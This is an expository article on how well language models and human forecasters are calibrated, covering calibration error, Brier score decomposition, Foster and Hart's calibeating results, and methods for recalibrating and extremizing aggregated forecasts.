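# How a Learner Can End Up Better Calibrated Than the Judge That Supervised It

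## What calibration is, and what it means to surpass the judge

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. A meteorologist's forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are well calibrated if it rains on seven in ten of those days. Researchers apply the same standard to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can attach a figure like "80% confident" to its answer, and readers want to know whether they can trust that figure.

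A learner's confidence often does not match its accuracy. One remedy is further training under a judge, a person or second model that reads the learner's answers and comments on whether its confidence was too high or too low. The learner can seemingly end up better calibrated than the judge, though one would expect the judge's own calibration to limit it. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller model on critiques of its confidence written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. On MATH-Perturb, a test built from altered versions of standard mathematics problems, the smaller model's calibration error after training was 0.432, compared with 0.526 for GPT-4o. Zero would be perfect, so both were poorly calibrated.

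How surprising this is depends on what a calibration error measures, and on which of GPT-4o's abilities the figure of 0.526 describes.

### Stated confidence and outcomes

Take a model that answers a question and says how likely its answer is to be right. Its stated confidence *C* is a number between 0 and 1. The outcome *Z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the usual formal condition: the model is perfectly calibrated if

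$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C) = C.$$

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level it uses. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so one wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, but ten wrong answers out of twenty at that level would suggest that it is overconfident.

A model's stated confidence can depend on how it is asked for. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in several formats, including a number from 0 to 100 and a choice of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". These two formats should rank the answers in much the same order, with a rank correlation near 1, but the correlation was 0.13. So when a learner is better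 calibrated than its judge, that result applies to the format used, and the judge might be better calibrated under another.

### Three scores

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. It states 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common score for such a record, and it is the "calibration error" in the GPT-4o result. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

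$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here the gap is 0.1 in the 90% bin, where the model was right 80% of the time, and 0.2 in the 60% bin, where it was right 40% of the time. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. Six of the ten answers are correct and four are incorrect, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in twelve pairs, the two tie in ten, and the incorrect answer has the higher confidence in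 two. That gives (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A score of 0.71 is fairly typical and not very good. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published values for factual questions and finds most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation at 0.71, a model that is wrong on a quarter of questions can cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but this also withholds 52% of its correct answers. AUROC also depends only on the order of the confidences. Adding five points to every confidence in the example leaves the score at 0.71, though it makes the model more overconfident.

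Both kinds of fault raise the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for a correct answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. A model that always gives 50% confidence scores exactly 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

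### The two parts of the Brier score

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, treat forecasting as two separate jobs. The forecaster sorts days into bins, putting together all the days that get the same forecast, and then labels each bin with a number. The Brier score splits accordingly. Take a bin with label *c*, in which it rained on a fraction *ā* of the days. The average squared error in that bin is

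$$(c - \bar a)^2 + \bar a(1 - \bar a),$$

the squared error of the label plus the variance of the weather inside the bin. Averaging over all days turns the first term into the calibration score and the second into the refinement score, so that

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration score} + \text{refinement score}.$$

Lower is better for both parts. The calibration score is similar to ECE but uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. For the ten answers, the calibration score is 0.025 and the refinement score is 0.200, which add up to the 0.225 found above. Most of this model's error therefore comes from poor sorting rather than miscalibrated confidence.

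Foster and Hart give the example of a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster, who knows the pattern, says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones. Another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days labelled 50%. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25, all of it refinement. A third forecaster says 75% before rain and 25% before dry weather. This forecaster is miscalibrated, with a calibration score of 0.0625, but separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, so the refinement score is 0 and the Brier score is also 0.0625. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone.

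The miscalibrated forecaster can easily be repaired by reading every 75% as 100% and every 25% as 0%. This doesn't work for the forecaster who always says 50%, because relabelling can't separate wet days from dry ones that got the same forecast. Similarly, a learner with the same information as its judge can become better calibrated by using only a record of past outcomes to correct the judge's labels. To get a lower refinement score than the judge, it must have information that the judge's confidence does not reflect.

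### How a low ECE can mislead

ECE measures only how well the confidence labels match accuracy, so a model can bring it to zero by discarding information. If the model in the example gave all ten answers 60%, its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer distinguish one answer from another. The table compares this with the model's original labels and with a proper correction of the two labels.

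| Stated confidence on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five (original) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five (corrected labels) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

The last two rows have equally good ECE. But the flat 60% is worse than the model's original confidences, because a reader can no longer tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

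Something close to this happens with real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten answers sampled from the same model, after adjusting both signals to past results. They used 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but only because it stayed near the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, it never went above 50%. Agreement among samples sorted the answers about twice as well (measured by how far the sorting brings the Brier score below that of a constant forecast), and it had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. ECE also depended heavily on the choice of bins. A third signal, read from the models' internal states, scored 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, moving from clearly worse than stated confidence to almost level with it.

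ECE can also fall because the model got better at the task. If a model gives every answer the same confidence *q*, and its accuracy *a* is lower than *q*, its ECE is *q* − *a*. With confidence fixed at 90%, an increase in accuracy from 50% to 70% lowers ECE from 0.4 to 0.2. The Brier score also falls, from 0.41 to 0.25.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, studied how often this distorts comparisons between models. They compared small models with large ones, and models with and without extended reasoning, and found that the bigger the difference in accuracy, the bigger the apparent difference in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). They then repeated the comparisons, controlling for accuracy in three ways: keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, reweighting one model's answers to match the other's accuracy, and having both models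 rate a shared pool of answers. The model with the lower raw ECE stayed ahead under all three controls in only 28% of 120 comparisons.

This affects how to interpret the GPT-4o result. The learner was better at math than the judge, solving 65.1% of the problems before training and 69.1% after, compared with 44.5% for GPT-4o. Its ECE was 0.480 before it saw any critiques, already lower than GPT-4o's. Its AUROC rose from 0.274 to 0.328, still well below chance, so its wrong answers tended to carry more confidence than its right ones. GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.683, was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the learner was, both before and after training.

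GPT-4o and the learner also had different kinds of calibration error. GPT-4o's figures are about what a model nearly certain of every answer would get, since complete certainty at 44.5% accuracy gives an ECE of 0.555. The learner's ECE of 0.480 can't come from overconfidence alone. With 65.1% of its answers correct, overconfidence can add at most 0.349, so at least 0.13 must come from underconfidence, where answers were right more often than the learner claimed. ECE doesn't distinguish between the two because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy.

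### Three things "the judge's calibration" can mean

The figure of 0.526 describes GPT-4o's confidence in answers it worked out unaided. As a judge, GPT-4o assessed the learner's answers with the reference solution available. A judge can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so it helps to separate its confidence in its own answers, its assessment of the learner's answers without the reference solution, and its assessment of those answers with the solution.

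Language models can be more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own than when it appears to come from someone else. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models a question with a candidate answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models' average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Their ECE was also higher, by 0.10 to 0.26. A judge that is badly overconfident about its own answers may therefore be much less overconfident about a learner's. It is hard to tell from this experiment how much less, because a real judge also evaluates answers that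 it would never have produced itself.

The answer key makes an even larger difference. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had models grade 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells, where the researchers could compute every true answer from a database. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 99.4% of the answers when it had the key and on 84.9% when it saw only the question and the answer. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, went from 88.4% with the key to 55.2% without it, so with the key it was more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 was without it.

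The 84.9% is also less impressive than it sounds, because only 20.4% of the answers were correct and a judge that rejected everything would have been right 79.6% of the time. The judges gave verdicts without confidence levels, but if we treat "correct" as a confidence of 100% and "incorrect" as 0%, the Brier score is the share of wrong verdicts. For Opus that is 0.006 with the key and 0.151 without it. A forecaster who knew only the overall share of correct answers, and said 20.4% every time, would score 0.162.

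When Opus judged without the key, about 62% of the answers it accepted were correct, as were about 8% of those it rejected. Replacing its verdicts with these two percentages would lower the Brier score to about 0.112. By the decomposition, roughly a quarter of the judge's error came from labelling, and the rest came from failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. A learner could in principle avoid the labelling error without knowing anything more about solar cells.

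So "the learner surpassed its judge" can be a modest claim or a very strong one. If it means surpassing the judge's confidence in its own answers, the learner is being compared with a number that may have played no part in the training. A judge that had the answer key mostly passed on whether the learner's answers were correct, and it could do that even if its confidence in its own mathematics was badly calibrated. The result with GPT-4o is of this kind. Surpassing the judge's assessment of the same answers without the key is a real achievement, because the learner must either correct the judge's labels or estimate its own reliability more accurately than an outside reader can from the text. Surpassing the assessment made with the key is close to impossible wherever the judge can use the key properly. The key is privileged information, which the judge has during training and the learner will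 not have in use. On the solar-cell questions, a learner without it would need a Brier score below 0.006 to beat Opus.

### What the learner has to beat

The learner is usually compared with a single judge, and a poor judge is easy to surpass. With several judges, the natural standard is to match the best of them, which is harder if nobody knows beforehand which one that will be. Foster and Hart cite Foster's 1991 definition, under which a forecaster is "as strong as" a group of others if, in the long run, its Brier score is no higher than the lowest score among them. If two judges score 0.20 and 0.24, the learner has to reach 0.20. Under a stricter version, the learner has to match the best weighted average of the judges' forecasts, which can score lower than any one of them.

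The most demanding comparison leaves the judges out and asks how well the same learner would have done if it had trained on the true outcomes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this a standard part of experiments in which a less capable model supplies the labels for a more capable one. They measure three performances: that of the weak judge, that of the strong learner trained on the judge's labels, and that of the same strong learner trained on the truth, which they call the ceiling. From these they compute the performance gap recovered:

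$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{learner} - \text{judge}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{judge}}.$$

The fraction works for Brier scores too. If the judge scores 0.24, the learner 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.16, the learner has recovered half of the gap. A fraction above zero means that the learner surpassed its judge, and the shortfall from 1 is the share of the gap that the judge's labels failed to recover. An experimenter can compute the fraction because they have the true answers. When a model knows more than anyone available to check it, its supervisor doesn't have those answers, and so can't measure the ceiling or how far the learner falls short of it.

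## Mathematical results on correcting a forecaster from its record

Suppose a meteorologist forecasts a 70% chance of rain on many days, and it rains on 40% of them. Someone who knows nothing about the weather except this record can beat the meteorologist by saying 40% whenever the meteorologist says 70%. The 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 on a rainy day and 0.49 on a dry one, so its Brier score on those days is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33. The 40% forecast has squared errors of 0.36 and 0.16, for a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 70% and 40%, which is the meteorologist's calibration score on those days. The remaining 0.24 is the refinement score.

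Relabelling every forecast in this way removes the whole calibration score, so anyone with the record can beat any miscalibrated forecaster. Foster and Hart, who use the same 70% and 40%, define "calibeating" as getting a Brier score lower than another forecaster's by at least that forecaster's calibration score. This is easy in hindsight, but the forecasts have to be made before anyone knows the 40%.

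### Correcting forecasts as they arrive

Foster and Hart give a simple rule for making the correction in real time. It replaces each of the meteorologist's forecasts with the share of rainy days among earlier days with the same forecast. If the meteorologist says 70%, and it rained on two of the five earlier days with that forecast, the corrected forecast is 40%. The first time a forecast appears, any number will do.

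For a forecaster who uses *m* different forecasts over *t* days, they prove that

$$0 \le \text{corrected Brier score} - \text{original refinement score} \le m\,\frac{\ln t + 1}{t}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the record grows, so in the long run the corrector gains the full calibration score. A few thousand cases can be enough to gain most of it. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the 4,530 solar-cell answers without the answer key, and its verdicts had a Brier score of 0.151. The best relabelling in hindsight lowers that to about 0.112. With two possible verdicts, the right-hand side is 0.004, so a corrector who started with no record and learned the truth after each verdict would have scored at most about 0.116.

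The guarantee holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses both. To see why, take only the days with one particular forecast. Let $x_i$ be 1 if it rained on the *i*-th of these days and 0 if it didn't, and let $\bar x_i$ be the average of the first *i* outcomes. The best single label in hindsight is $\bar x_n$, but on day *i* the corrector only has $\bar x_{i-1}$. A standard formula for updating a variance links the two:

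$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar x_n)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{i}\Bigr)(x_i - \bar x_{i-1})^2.$$

The left side is the total squared error of the best label in hindsight. The corrector's total squared error is the right side without the factors $1 - 1/i$, so it exceeds the left side by the sum of $(x_i - \bar x_{i-1})^2/i$. No squared error exceeds 1, so this excess is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is at most ln *n* + 1. Over 1,000 days, not knowing the final average adds less than 8 to the total squared error, or less than 0.008 a day. The formula holds for any list of numbers, so the proof needs no assumption about the weather.

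The bound falls to a quarter of its size if the corrector adds one imaginary earlier day, with an outcome of one half, to the record of each forecast. Foster and Hart show that no procedure can guarantee a much smaller bound.

The guarantee compares the corrector only with the best fixed label for each forecast. Suppose a forecaster says 70% equally often in two years, and it rains on 40% of those days in the first year and all of them in the second. It rains on 70% of those days overall, so the calibration score is zero and the guarantee implies no improvement, although someone who noticed the change could do much better. The rule also needs forecasts to repeat, because it looks up earlier days with the same forecast. If a forecaster never gives the same number twice, the corrector has to round the forecasts or fit a smooth curve to the record, as researchers often do with human forecasts.

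### Why a calibrated corrector has to randomize

The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated. The running averages keep changing, so the corrector may announce most numbers only once or twice, and the frequency of rain on those few days can be far from the number announced. A second corrector could then beat the first, a third could beat the second, and so on, with errors building up. Foster and Hart avoid this with a procedure that sorts days by both the meteorologist's forecast and the corrector's own. Ideally, the corrector would announce a number equal to the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same pair of forecasts, but sometimes no such number exists.

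No deterministic rule can guarantee good calibration on every sequence. An opponent could make it rain exactly when the corrector announces less than 50%. Every announcement would then be off by at least 50 percentage points, and the calibration score would be at least 0.25. Real weather doesn't behave like this, but a guarantee for every sequence has to cover this case.

The corrector avoids this problem by choosing its announcement at random. The opponent may know the probabilities and the whole history, but must choose the day's weather before seeing which number is drawn. Foster and Hart prove that, with suitable probabilities, the corrector is calibrated (up to the spacing of the numbers it may announce) and still calibeats the meteorologist. The random choice can be between close neighbours such as 49% and 50%, so a reader would hardly notice it. They also describe a weaker standard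 that a deterministic procedure can meet, called continuous calibration, which pools nearby forecasts instead of treating 49% and 50% as unrelated.

### Calibration without knowledge

The randomized procedure is calibrated even if the meteorologist gives the same forecast every day, so that the forecasts contain no information. Foster and Vohra (1998) had already proved this special case in *Asymptotic Calibration*. They showed that a forecaster who may randomize can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, on any sequence of events.

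Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. Suppose the opponent had to commit to a strategy first, possibly a random one. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain, announce it, and be calibrated. By the minimax theorem for two-player games, the forecaster can guarantee the same result when it moves first, provided it uses the right random strategy. So some random strategy is calibrated against every opponent. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that in general the error of such strategies can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes at least four times as many forecasts.

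Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. Stricter tests, which also check calibration on selected days, can catch some uninformed forecasts. If the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet days, a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. It fails on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer could carry out.

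The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, then some randomized strategy can pass it at least 95% of the time on every sequence without knowing those probabilities. Such a strategy can be extremely hard to compute. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which much of cryptography assumes to be infeasible.

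The Brier score alone doesn't solve this problem. A score of 0.20 might be excellent where the weather is erratic and poor where it is regular, and a tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell which. Foster and Vohra point out that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters, but not for testing one against an unknown truth. Testing whether a learner has surpassed its judge only requires comparing the two. The comparison should use their refinement scores on the same questions, provided that both use only a few confidence levels.

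### Other scores, and decisions

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by stating the true probability. Every decision problem also gives a proper scoring rule if we score a forecast by the loss to someone who acts on it. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who is calibrated in the usual sense is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, but a forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score does not necessarily do so under the other rules.

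Their counterexample has ten days, five of them rainy. Forecaster A says 20% on five days, one of which is rainy, and 80% on the other five, four of which are rainy. Forecaster B says 100% on two rainy days, 0% on two dry days, and 50% on the remaining six, three of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's Brier score is 0.16 and B's is 0.15, so B calibeats A. But someone who only has to guess whether it will rain gets eight days right by following A and seven by following B. (Foster and Hart use a smoother scoring rule, under which A's advantage is tiny.)

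For decisions like this, the simple averaging rule can fail completely. Suppose a forecaster says the same thing every day, and dry and rainy days alternate, starting with a dry one. If the corrector first announces 50%, the running average is 50% before every dry day and below 50% before every rainy day. Someone who expects rain whenever the announced chance is at least 50% will be wrong every day, while someone who always expects rain will be right half the time. The rule still keeps its guarantee under scoring rules where a small change in the forecast has only a proportionally small effect on the loss.

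The randomized procedure works for every bounded proper scoring rule. Foster and Hart trace this to a property they call complete calibeating, which is calibration on every combination of the original forecast and the corrected one. B lacks this property, because it never rained on the three days when A forecast 20% and B forecast 50%. With complete calibeating, people who act on the corrected forecasts can ignore the original ones, because no fixed way of using both would have served them better in the long run.

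Two other 2026 papers derive guarantees for general scoring rules from online learning, the study of learners that repeatedly make a prediction and then see the outcome. The standard measure in online learning is regret, a learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed prediction in hindsight. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, observe that the refinement score is the loss from the best fixed label for each forecast. A corrector can therefore calibeat by running a separate low-regret learner for each forecast the meteorologist uses. The simplest such learner announces the past average, which is the prediction that would have been best so far.

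Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that any lower limit on regret is a lower limit for calibeating, which establishes the best possible rates. Under the Brier score, the corrector's total excess loss over *T* days grows in proportion to log *T*. For bounded proper scoring rules, the best guaranteed limit on that loss grows with the square root of *T*, so the corrector may need far more outcomes to reach the same average excess loss. Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026), in *Calibeating for general proper losses*, independently used regret minimization to get guarantees that hold for many scoring rules at once.

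Known procedures still trade off calibeating against being calibrated. For yes-or-no events, the randomized procedure of Foster and Hart has a total excess loss and a total calibration error that both grow roughly as the cube root of *T*. Chen and colleagues reduce the excess loss to the optimal log *T*, but their bound on the calibration error is weaker, growing roughly as the square root of *T*. They leave open whether one procedure can have the better rate for both.

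### Several forecasters

With several forecasters, the simple rule treats each combination of forecasts as a single label. If A says 20% and B says 50%, the corrector looks up the earlier days with exactly that pair and forecasts the share of those days on which it rained. Foster and Hart show that this rule calibeats every forecaster at once. In the long run, it also does at least as well as the best single forecaster and the best weighted average of their forecasts.

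The combination rule can score much better than either forecaster or any weighted average of the two. If the ten days of the counterexample repeat indefinitely, the better forecaster, B, has a Brier score of 0.15, and the best weighted average of A and B scores about 0.107. The combination rule's score approaches zero because each pair of forecasts occurs with only one kind of weather. Here the corrector improves on the refinement of both sources, again without using any knowledge about the weather, by combining information that neither forecaster had in full.

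The drawback is that five forecasters who each use eleven different forecasts (0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%) can produce 161,051 combinations, and the corrector needs several past outcomes for each one that occurs often. Chen and colleagues propose correcting each forecaster separately, which takes only 55 running averages in this case, and then combining the corrected forecasts with weights that depend on how well each has done so far. The penalty for adding forecasters then grows only with the logarithm of their number, which they prove is the best possible rate.

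But this method only guarantees a score as good as the best forecaster's after correction. In the ten-day example that score is 0.15, since A and B are already calibrated, and even a plain weighted average can beat it. A corrector with a short record may be limited to this guarantee, because the larger gain depends on learning what each combination means.

### What the corrector cannot do

All of these methods need outcomes. You can't tell from forecasts alone whether 70% should become 40% or 90%, because a forecaster could give the same forecasts whether it rained on 40% of those days or 90%. Outcomes can take years to arrive. Foster and Vohra quote figures from the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts about financial markets and world politics, made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios, of which 15% came true. If we treat the 65% as a single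 label, replacing it with 15% would lower the Brier score from 0.378 to 0.128, but a corrector would have had to wait ten years for the first outcomes.

Correcting a single source also adds no knowledge of the subject. The lower bound of zero in Foster and Hart's guarantee means that the averaging rule never gets a Brier score below the refinement score of the forecasts it corrects. To get below that score, a learner needs another source of information, such as a second judge or its own knowledge of the questions.

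## Studies of human forecasters: averaging and recalibrating

Calibeating is hard to apply to people who forecast world events. They answer a handful of questions, can pick any number between 0 and 100%, and may wait months to learn what happened. Researchers therefore tend to correct human forecasts with a smooth curve with only one or two parameters. They also have many people's forecasts of the same event, which they can combine.

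### A correction in log odds

The usual curve is a straight line on the scale of log odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at 50% and grow without limit towards either end. If *p* is the stated probability and *c* the corrected one, the correction is

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \gamma \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

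A slope *γ* above 1 pushes forecasts away from the middle, and a slope below 1 pulls them toward it. The other parameter, *δ*, raises all forecasts if it is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1. When both parameters equal 1, the forecasts stay the same.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, review the research that uses this curve. One of the studies they review, by Turner and colleagues (2014), used forecasts from 1,401 volunteers on 176 world events. The volunteers logged on to a website when they liked and answered whichever questions interested them. Every question had the form "will X happen by date Y?", such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011.

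Turner and colleagues fitted each correction to nine tenths of the events, used it to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth until they had predictions for all 176 events. They split the events at random rather than by date, so a correction could draw on events that ended after the one it was predicting, which is impossible when forecasting in real time.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the simple average |
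|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the probabilities | about 0.153 | |
| Average the probabilities, then correct | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct each forecast, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Individual curves, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Individual curves, then average the log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

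Correcting each forecast and then averaging in log odds was the best of the methods that used one correction curve for everybody, and it beat the simple average on 86% of the events. That curve is a straight line in log odds, so averaging the log odds first and then correcting would give the same result. This method's advantage over the two above it in the table must therefore come from averaging log odds instead of probabilities.

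The second row already shows most of the improvement. Correcting the average afterwards hardly changes how events rank by likelihood, since a curve with a positive slope preserves their order. Changing only the probabilities assigned to them brought an improvement of 21.9%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.8% to 35.4%, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

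The versions with individual curves gave each volunteer a separate slope and shift. Many volunteers had made only a few forecasts, and some only one, so the model assumed that their parameters came from a common distribution and pulled the estimates for these volunteers towards the group average. This approach had the lowest Brier score, 0.110. But the single shared curve did better on 131 of the 176 events, so the small overall gain came from large gains on a minority of events. Turner and colleagues concluded that individual curves were not worth the added complexity.

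### What the correction did

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 70%, 90% and 20%. Turner and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.158 and a *δ* of 0.497 for the best shared curve, which changes these forecasts to 57%, 86% and 9%. In log odds, the corrected forecasts are 0.28, 1.85 and −2.30. They average −0.06, which is a probability of 49%. Without the correction, averaging the probabilities would give 60%, and averaging the log odds would give 63%.

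So the correction lowered the combined forecast, although a slope above 1 on its own would have raised it. With these values, the curve lowers every forecast that is below about 99%. Moving from 60% to 49% reduces the squared error from 0.36 to 0.24 if the event does not happen, and raises it from 0.16 to 0.27 if it does.

This suited the questions, because most of the events did not happen and the volunteers had overestimated the chance of change. Much of the gain therefore came from lowering probabilities. The 86% is also less striking than it looks, because a lower forecast scores better on every event that does not happen. If the questions had asked whether things would stay the same, the fitted curve would have raised forecasts, with the same slope and *δ* replaced by 1/*δ*. Applying the curve from these events to a set where half the answers are yes could easily make good forecasts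 worse.

### Why an average is too timid

The simple average of different forecasts is uncalibrated even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved this in *Combining probability forecasts* for any weighted average that gives some weight to at least two of the forecasts.

The direction of the error follows from a short calculation. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two calibrated forecasts, *q* their average, and *Z* the outcome, 1 or 0. Because $p_1$ is calibrated, the average of $p_1 Z$ over many cases equals the average of $p_1^2$, and the same holds for $p_2$. Putting these into the formula for *q* gives

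$$\mathrm{E}[q(Z - q)] = \tfrac14\,\mathrm{E}[(p_1 - p_2)^2].$$

The right side is positive unless the forecasters always agree. The average, *q*, matches the overall frequency of events, so a positive value means that *q* is too close to the middle, with events happening more often than *q* where *q* is high and less often where it is low.

Forecasters A and B from Foster and Hart's ten-day example were both perfectly calibrated. The average of their forecasts is above 50% on all five rainy days and below 50% on all five dry ones. But on six of the ten days it is only 65% or 35%, and its Brier score is about 0.11. Rounding every average to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, would reduce the score to zero.

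This kind of adjustment moves a combined probability away from the middle and towards 0 or 1, and researchers call it extremizing. In the simplest version, *δ* is 1 and the adjustment just raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1, and 80% becomes 89%.

The first reason Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* is that the probability scale is bounded, so errors near either end pull the average toward the middle. Suppose an event has a 95% chance, or odds of 19 to 1, and two people misjudge the odds by a factor of five in opposite directions. One says 99% and the other 79%. Their average is 89%, because there is less room for error above 95% than below it. Averaging their log odds instead would give exactly 95%. Baron and colleagues say that this distortion does not affect the median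 or, arguably, averages of log odds.

Their other explanation is that people make less extreme forecasts when they know they are missing information. Someone whose limited evidence supports a 90% forecast may say 70%, since others probably know more. This caution is sensible for one person, but a group may together hold most of the missing evidence, and averaging their forecasts keeps the caution. If this explanation is right, experts' forecasts should need less extremizing than amateurs', and Han and Budescu report that Baron and colleagues found this.

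Han and Budescu's results suggest that a correction suited to averages can be wrong for the individual forecasts behind them. They took forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment that 99 experts had given the European Central Bank between 2001 and 2017, each spread over several ranges, and found the slope that would have given each forecast its best score. A slope below 1 makes a forecast less extreme. The median slope was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so about half or more of the forecasts would have scored better if they had been less extreme. Each slope was fitted after the outcome was known, so these figures describe past errors and don't show how to correct new forecasts.

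### Shared and separate evidence

How far to extremize depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they all work from the same evidence and make small random mistakes, averaging cancels the mistakes and the result needs no extremizing. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, argue that people more often disagree because they know different things, or attend to different parts of what they know. Averaging then dilutes evidence that should be added together.

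They give the example of a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it comes up heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters watched this same flip, each says 2/3, and the right combined forecast is also 2/3. But if each saw a different flip of the same coin, and both flips came up heads, the right combined forecast is 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 in either case, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which combined forecast is right.

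The general rule for separate evidence is simple in log odds. Suppose *n* people start from the same prior log odds $L_0$, and their evidence is independent once we fix whether the event happens. If $L_i$ is the log odds that person *i* reports, then

$$L_{\text{combined}} = L_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_i - L_0).$$

Each person's evidence is the distance their log odds moved from the starting point, and these distances add up when the evidence is separate. If two people start from even odds and each say 70%, each has odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying these gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If they had the same evidence, the answer would still be 70%. For *n* people starting from even odds, the right slope for the average log odds is *n* when all the evidence is separate and 1 when all of it is shared. Most real groups presumably fall between the two, which is one reason to distrust a slope carried over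 from another group. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects more generally that extremizing gives the analyst an extra number to choose.

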